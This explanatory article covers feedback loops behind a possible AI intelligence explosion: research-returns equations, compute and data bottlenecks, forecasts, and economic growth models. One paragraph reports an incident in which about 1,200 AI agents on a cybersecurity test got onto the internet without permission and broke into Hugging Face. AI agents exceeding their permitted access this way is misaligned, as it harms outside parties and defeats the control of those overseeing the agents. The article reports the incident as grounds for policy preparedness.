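# Feedback loops and second-order effects of advanced AI on security, governance and the economy after AGI

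## Feedback loops, second-order effects and the limits of straight-line forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. One such system could keep a company's accounts, handle its tax disputes and plan its research, work now done by different people. Much of the debate about what happens after AGI concerns feedback. AI may speed up the development of better AI, and profits may fund more development, while governments, rivals and workers react in ways that change its course. How fast the world changes depends heavily on which of these effects amplify the change and which dampen it.

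Forecasts of AGI vary with how it is defined. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Many people who do intellectual work would fail this test.

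When a town opens a bypass, the drive to work gets shorter. That is a first-order effect, the direct result of a change. Over the next few years, the shorter drive leads people to buy houses further out, and their cars fill the bypass. That is a second-order effect, a result of how people, markets or states react to the change.

In a feedback loop, a change sets off a chain of reactions that comes back to affect the original change. A reinforcing loop makes that change larger, as when interest left in a savings account earns more interest. A balancing loop makes it smaller, as when a thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm. Most real situations contain both kinds of loop, and the two rarely start at the same moment.

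### Three meanings of "more of the same"

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that recent change will continue, but it could continue in different ways. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 50 in its first year. If it keeps adding 50 a year, it follows a straight line. If it keeps growing by 50% a year, its growth is exponential. If the percentage itself rises by, say, half each year, from 50% to 75% to 112.5%, its growth is super-exponential.

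| Year | Adds 50 a year | Grows 50% a year | Growth rate rises by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 225 | 263 |
| 3 | 250 | 338 | 558 |
| 4 | 300 | 506 | 1,499 |
| 5 | 350 | 759 | 5,294 |

After one year, nobody could tell the three paths apart. Two years may not be enough either, since a measurement error of 10% either way would leave each path overlapping its neighbour. By the fifth year, the largest figure is fifteen times the smallest.

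Forecasters usually want a date, and the dates differ just as widely. The quantity reaches 1,000 after eighteen years if it grows by 50 a year, during the sixth year if it grows at a steady 50%, and during the fourth if the growth rate itself rises. This last, super-exponential path is also very sensitive to how quickly the growth rate rises, which is very hard to estimate from a short and noisy series. If the rate rises by a quarter each year instead of by half, the fifth-year figure drops from about 5,300 to about 1,900.

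### Good's machine, and the loops that came after it

The best-known argument that AI could follow the steepest of these paths comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that someone had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work. He expected the transition to be very short, and valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

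The later, famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often leave out when they quote the passage.

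Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build this machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but he was closer on the design, expecting a very large artificial neural net with a strong command of language. The weak point in his argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might design one only slightly better, and the next step might be smaller or take longer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates, namely how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

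Good also treated machine design as a single activity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, divides it into three loops with very different generation times (the time one cycle takes).

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other non-hardware parts of AI. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take much less time. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip does more. This loop takes many months because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough new chips to matter. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories to produce more chips. Building a new factory takes years.

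All three are forms of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense that AI helps make better AI. If the software loop alone sustains an acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and colleagues gave rough odds that each loop, once AI does all the work in it, is strong enough by itself to keep progress accelerating: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The researchers expect the software loop to start first and run fastest, but they are least confident that it will keep accelerating. They also estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits, compared with a millionfold gain from chip technology and a hundred-thousandfold gain from making more chips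 with energy captured on Earth.

In their "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. A straight-line forecast would be far too high if it were based on the fast period, and would miss the later progress if it were based on the stall.

Another reinforcing loop is financial. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes how a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or more an hour doing an office employee's work, and the owner can spend the difference on more chips. By its figures, which date from late 2025, the leading AI companies' computing power was growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. This growth is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI, Anthropic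 and xAI had by then also raised roughly $94 billion in funding, so sales were not the only source of money for chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could use a burst of AI progress to turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one. That state could then secure more of the chips and energy needed for the next AI advance, and so extend its lead.

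The loop through jobs is slower and more speculative. Employers and governments need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which gives ordinary workers some political influence. If AI takes over the work, that influence shrinks, and workers have less power to slow or shape the next round of automation. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about the state, that once machines perform its key functions, anyone trying to seize power needs the cooperation of fewer people.

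### What pushes back

Diminishing returns are one balancing loop in research, because scientists make the easy discoveries first and each advance leaves harder problems. Scarce inputs create another. The faster AI companies grow, the more they bid for the same chips, electricity and data, which raises prices and lengthens queues. A third is imitation, which reduces a company's lead because rivals can see from a profitable model what is possible and have a reason to copy it.

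Accidents can lead to regulation. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test for the company got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a paper that cites the episode, Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to prepare ways to pause automated AI research.

They also list obstacles that are more like bottlenecks than loops. A bottleneck is an input or task that nobody can speed up, so it limits the whole process. Long training runs may be one, and research tasks that AI still cannot do may be another.

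A reinforcing loop can produce only limited growth. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and gains 50, which leads to a further gain of 25, then 12.5, and so on. The loop doubles the effect of the initial gain, but the quantity approaches 200 without ever passing it. A stronger loop may produce steady exponential growth, as in the savings account. Robots that build robots at a constant pace would double in number at regular intervals. Each doubling would come sooner than the last only if the robots also improved the design of robots. For AI software, the dividing line is whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's efficiency.

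Technology offers examples of the weaker cases. Electric light changed daily life, but 80,000 Hours notes that it did not lead households to buy ever more lamps in a self-sustaining cycle. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. This is a reinforcing loop, but people do much of the work in each cycle. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of that work machines take over.

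Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Davidson and colleagues allow for a case in which AI replaces human researchers, progress jumps to a much faster pace, and then the pace stops rising. People living through the jump might well call it an explosion anyway. No feedback loop accelerates forever. The simplest equations for a strong loop give infinite progress in a finite time. Chan and colleagues rule this out because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

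### Why forecasts single out the years after 2027

Much of the attention to the year 2027 comes from one scenario, *AI 2027*, which a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, follows by early 2028.

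The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since shifted considerably. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

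Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is narrower than AGI. They also give a 35–65% chance that a broader milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to AGI.

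METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as it used to be. This estimate moved the AI safety community most. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it. The article adds that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

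In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also warns that small changes in acceleration shift the dates dramatically, as in the table above, which probably explains some of the swings in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Several of these forecasters revised their views after reading the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

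People inside the laboratories give slightly later dates. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. He still lists continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. He has also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public, so it may overstate his confidence a little. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

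Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, reach a similar date by extrapolation. They measure the length of a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this continues, AI will handle research projects of several months by mid-2028. The doubling time was previously about seven months, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated what AI can do now. The current trend may not last either.

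Some of the balancing forces could strengthen in the same years. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of online data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, though AI companies may get round this with data that their models generate and test. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that progress slows gradually after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to scale up, and that a self-sustaining software loop starts only in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks AI would by then have been doing its own research for several years.

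## Theory: when AI that speeds up AI research produces runaway progress

I. J. Good treated an intelligence explosion as certain once a machine could design better machines. Whether he was right depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists compare the two with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

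Progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Progress is how much A rises in a year, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, it raises progress only about 1.5 times, because some newcomers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a given team can achieve by about 30%. Ideas seem to get harder to find in most industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has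 required ever more research effort.

With a fixed team of human researchers, then, growth in A gradually slows. AI changes this by changing L. Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and a company has a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

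and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

Growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, only the last term can change the growth rate. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

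Most researchers write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the AI workforce, so each cycle adds more than the one before. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the usual r is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1.

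Small differences in β add up over time. The table shows this for λ = 0.6, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| β | r = λ/β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.5 years | 16.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last in the top row and about 11% more in the bottom row. The paths again look alike at first, and after three doublings the slowest is only about half a year behind the fastest.

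### Estimates of r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare how fast the number of researchers and efficiency have grown in the past. If the number of researchers doubled every year while efficiency doubled every nine months, r would be about 1.3. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from such evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists their range for r as 1 to 4. He also lists an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, which would mean that progress fades.

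In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Language models had the highest central value, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields extended well below 1. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is crude because it leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also contributed.

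Chan and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, they found that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

This calculation ignores any shortage of computing power or data. It also uses a λ above 1, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23.

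Full automation could also start with a jump in the amount of research labor, which the calculation leaves out. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces) per day. In one set of tests, AI produced about half a million tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a day. These figures imply about 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

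The historical estimates of r may be too low or too high. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and counting researchers misses the value of a few exceptionally good ones, which would make the estimates too low. But AI companies were adding chips very quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more computing power, which would make the estimates too high.

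### Progress in capability and in efficiency

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, AI improves in both capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) and efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

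Runaway progress requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less AI labor.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible values for the model's six inputs, and 49% produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from the past. The runs without an explosion are more informative: in 37% of all simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, while the reverse happened in only 7%.

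His central estimate of the returns for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and that range also extends below 1. So the result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance, and the sources differ widely on this. One estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, is that efficiency more than triples each year. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at any scale, is that it rises about 9% a year. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

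The model doesn't account for experiments' need for computing power, which could make an explosion less likely, or for the possibility that AI develops better research judgement than any human, which could make one more likely. It also assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks, so the model can't describe what happens after full automation.

### Faster than exponential, but always finite

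In the top row of the table, each doubling takes less time than the last. If this went on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Efficiency would pass every finite level before that date, and its graph would rise towards a vertical line there, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. A model can still be useful if it fits the real path until some limit applies.

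He argues that even the idealised mathematics makes an asymptote look easier to reach than it is. Jones's equation treats feedback as continuous, so each small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, improvements come in rounds that each take time (the generation time). Suppose each round takes three months and squares the efficiency of the software. Starting from 2, efficiency passes 65,000 after a year and 4 billion three months later. This is far faster than exponential growth, but efficiency remains finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds can be completed by then.

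Progress can reach an asymptote only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time, so the generation time, or length of each round, has to approach zero quickly enough. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. But if the rounds shrank only to a half, a third, a quarter of the original length, and so on, their total would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote however much AI improved in each round. Even a small and shrinking gain per round can be enough to reach an asymptote if the rounds get shorter fast enough.

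Ord thinks that generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum. AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but that alone is unlikely to improve AI very much. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

He therefore thinks an explosion could quite plausibly go through several stages. Growth starts at the pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. Someone who saw monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would know that progress was accelerating, but not that an asymptote lay ahead, so he suggests that governments might require leading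 AI companies to report their generation times.

The choice of measure also matters. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, this average becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. The system could still be poor at every task outside that set.

### Computing power for experiments

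AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, they may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how this elasticity changes the condition for an explosion. If it is above 1, careful planning can replace enough experiments that the condition is still r > 1. If it is exactly 1, the condition also depends on labour's share of the research effort, so if labour contributes a third and computing power the rest, r has to be above 3. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion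 would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI.

The middle case would be enough to reverse the more optimistic estimates. According to an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ho and Whitfill calculated that giving computing power a weight of two-thirds divides the effective returns by about three, which brings them below 1.

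Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that people and chips can readily replace each other. Their second model, which assumed that experiments have to get bigger as the leading AI models do, gave −0.10. That is statistically no different from zero and suggests that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

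The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio differed from a third but stayed constant, the error would matter little, but if it changed over time, it could badly distort the second model's results.

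One reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people already predict how large models will behave from very small ones, and that AI may find better ways to do this. It is less clear whether such predictions hold for new kinds of algorithms at the largest scales.

Even if computing power does limit progress, the limit could be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson explains that, under a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.8, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days. Limited computing power could therefore stop progress from accelerating indefinitely but still allow a very abrupt change.

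A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs. Tadepalli cites research that traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of this came from improvements that work equally well at any scale, and the rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. If companies stopped adding chips, progress of this kind might run out. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they might have found different methods.

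### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Some researchers think that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. If so, AI researchers would need a growing supply of good training data as well as good ideas. Having models generate and test their own data works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and coding. Chan and colleagues expect this approach to suit AI research too, since an AI agent can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved. In biology, feedback from the real world is slower and costs more.

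An acceleration might therefore be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but improves much more slowly at what the rest of the economy needs. Even a narrow system might find a method that broadens the acceleration, such as a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

AI will help with some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls once the other process uses most of the computing power. Progress also stalls when a process has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a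 chip at 50% of its capacity can improve only twofold.

The main reply is that AI doesn't have to do everything, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. In Tadepalli's central case, each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that people still do. Chan and colleagues cite an economy-wide model in which fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks. However, there is little evidence on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or how much they would delay the rest.

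Long training runs set a minimum time between generations of AI. Improvements made after training partly avoid this limit. More efficient methods also let a new model reach a given level sooner, though a company may instead use them to train a better model in the same time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these workarounds can go. Even if every run took three months, progress could be very rapid. If each run made AI ten times more efficient, four runs would make it 10,000 times more efficient within a year.

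### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation has the odd implication that, for any λ above zero, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps can't begin until others have finished.

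A similar limit applies to AI research. Some parts of an experiment can't start until earlier parts finish, and more chips don't shorten the wait. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

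If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. So a historical r below 1 would still rule out an explosion in this model, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

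A new copy of an AI researcher can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of training. But copies share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and is mostly unsure about when. To find the group size at which extra AI agents stop helping, he proposes giving larger and larger groups the same research problem for the same length of time.

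### The strength of the loop so far

Most of these models describe a time when AI does all or most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop is now. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They avoid relying on the term "recursive self-improvement" because, as two of them explain in a note published by METR, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people.

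The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers. The first is how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, which is essentially r. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software is more efficient. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. Because the numbers multiply, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

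Cunningham and colleagues use data on past progress to estimate the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The third depends on their measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the product to be above 1, the second number has to be above about 0.15, which means each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

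The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period in which new models probably helped more and more, so the latest gains may be larger. The METR note doesn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, because the evidence for each bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

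The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than efficiency, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%. To work this out, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI, but they found no data on how much goes to running AI.

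## Theory: how automation feeds back into growth, wages and taxes

As described earlier, an acceleration in AI research may not spread to the wider economy. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether it does depends on how much each further doubling of software efficiency adds to output. If the first doubling adds 4%, the next 2%, the next 1%, and so on, output levels off about 8% higher, even if the doublings come every week.

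Money can flow back into AI long before any change shows up in GDP. One company can spend its profits on more chips without raising their price much, but a whole economy can't. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide loops to be slower than the software loop. Other businesses also have to retrain staff and reorganise. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that general-purpose technologies can require large investments of this kind before statisticians can measure any gain.

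### Research sectors that speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors whose discoveries help one another. In the technological loop, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computing power.

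The economic feedback loop is weak today because extra output can be invested in more machines but can't create more workers, so each new machine adds less output than the last. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, investing in AI can add labour as well.

Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, when the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. A sector that is too weak to accelerate alone can still contribute to explosive growth. Suppose a 10% improvement in software raises yearly progress by 5% in software and 6% in chips, while a 10% improvement in chips raises it by 5% in chips and 6% in software. If only one of them improved, its growth would slow, because each 10% improvement would raise its yearly progress by only 5%. But if both improve by 10%, yearly progress in each rises by 11%, which is just enough for growth to accelerate.

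In a simple version of the model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on the labour share, how fast ideas get harder to find in each sector, and how many tasks AI has taken over. Using historical estimates for the first two, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, steady growth would be twice as fast. Automating chip research matters much more than automating the production of ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have been much milder in chips than elsewhere.

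In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and simulated output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. The researchers calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, but it leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold for a singularity might take many decades to reach it.

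The low threshold depends on a standard formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes. If a task that accounts for 10% of spending becomes a thousand times cheaper, output doubles. If it becomes a million times cheaper, output quadruples, and output keeps rising without limit as the price falls further. Few real tasks behave like this. Once photocopying is cheap enough, for example, an office makes all the copies it can use, and further price cuts add little to its output.

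### The slowest task sets the pace

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, presents a model in which bottlenecks can hold back growth however good AI becomes at other tasks. Explosive growth is still possible in the model if AI fully takes over both production and research.

Suppose every product takes an hour of desk work and an hour of hands-on work, and AI starts doing the desk work for free. If all the desk workers retrain, twice as many people can do hands-on work, and the economy makes twice as much. It can't make more than that, because each product still needs an hour of hands-on work. Economists call the hands-on work a weak link.

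Output at most doubles here because the two kinds of work come in fixed proportions. In practice, people can often adjust a little, for instance by planning a building more carefully to save on bricklaying. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the gain when nobody changes jobs:

Output multiplies by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows the case where s is one half. The last column assumes that the workers and machines that did the free tasks all move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there.

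| σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no change | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. With that value, AI that did all of today's software work for free would raise US output by less than 1%, since software is about 2% of GDP. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and AI that did it for free would raise output by just under a fifth.

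These are one-off gains. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti model a loop in which automation speeds up research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They set the pace from US history, in which they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues this pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend.

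If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, permanently reserving 3% of tasks for people makes no visible difference for 75 years. We might therefore be unable to tell from the next few decades of economic data whether some essential tasks will always need people.

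Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over by each date, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The same figures are some evidence against Cobb-Douglas. In them, the share of tasks done by machines rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Under Cobb-Douglas, capital's share of income should have risen by a similar amount, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. This suggests that tasks take up a smaller share of total spending as they become cheaper, as the weak-link argument implies.

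Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, much as Tadepalli found for AI research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will learn the tasks it can't yet do.

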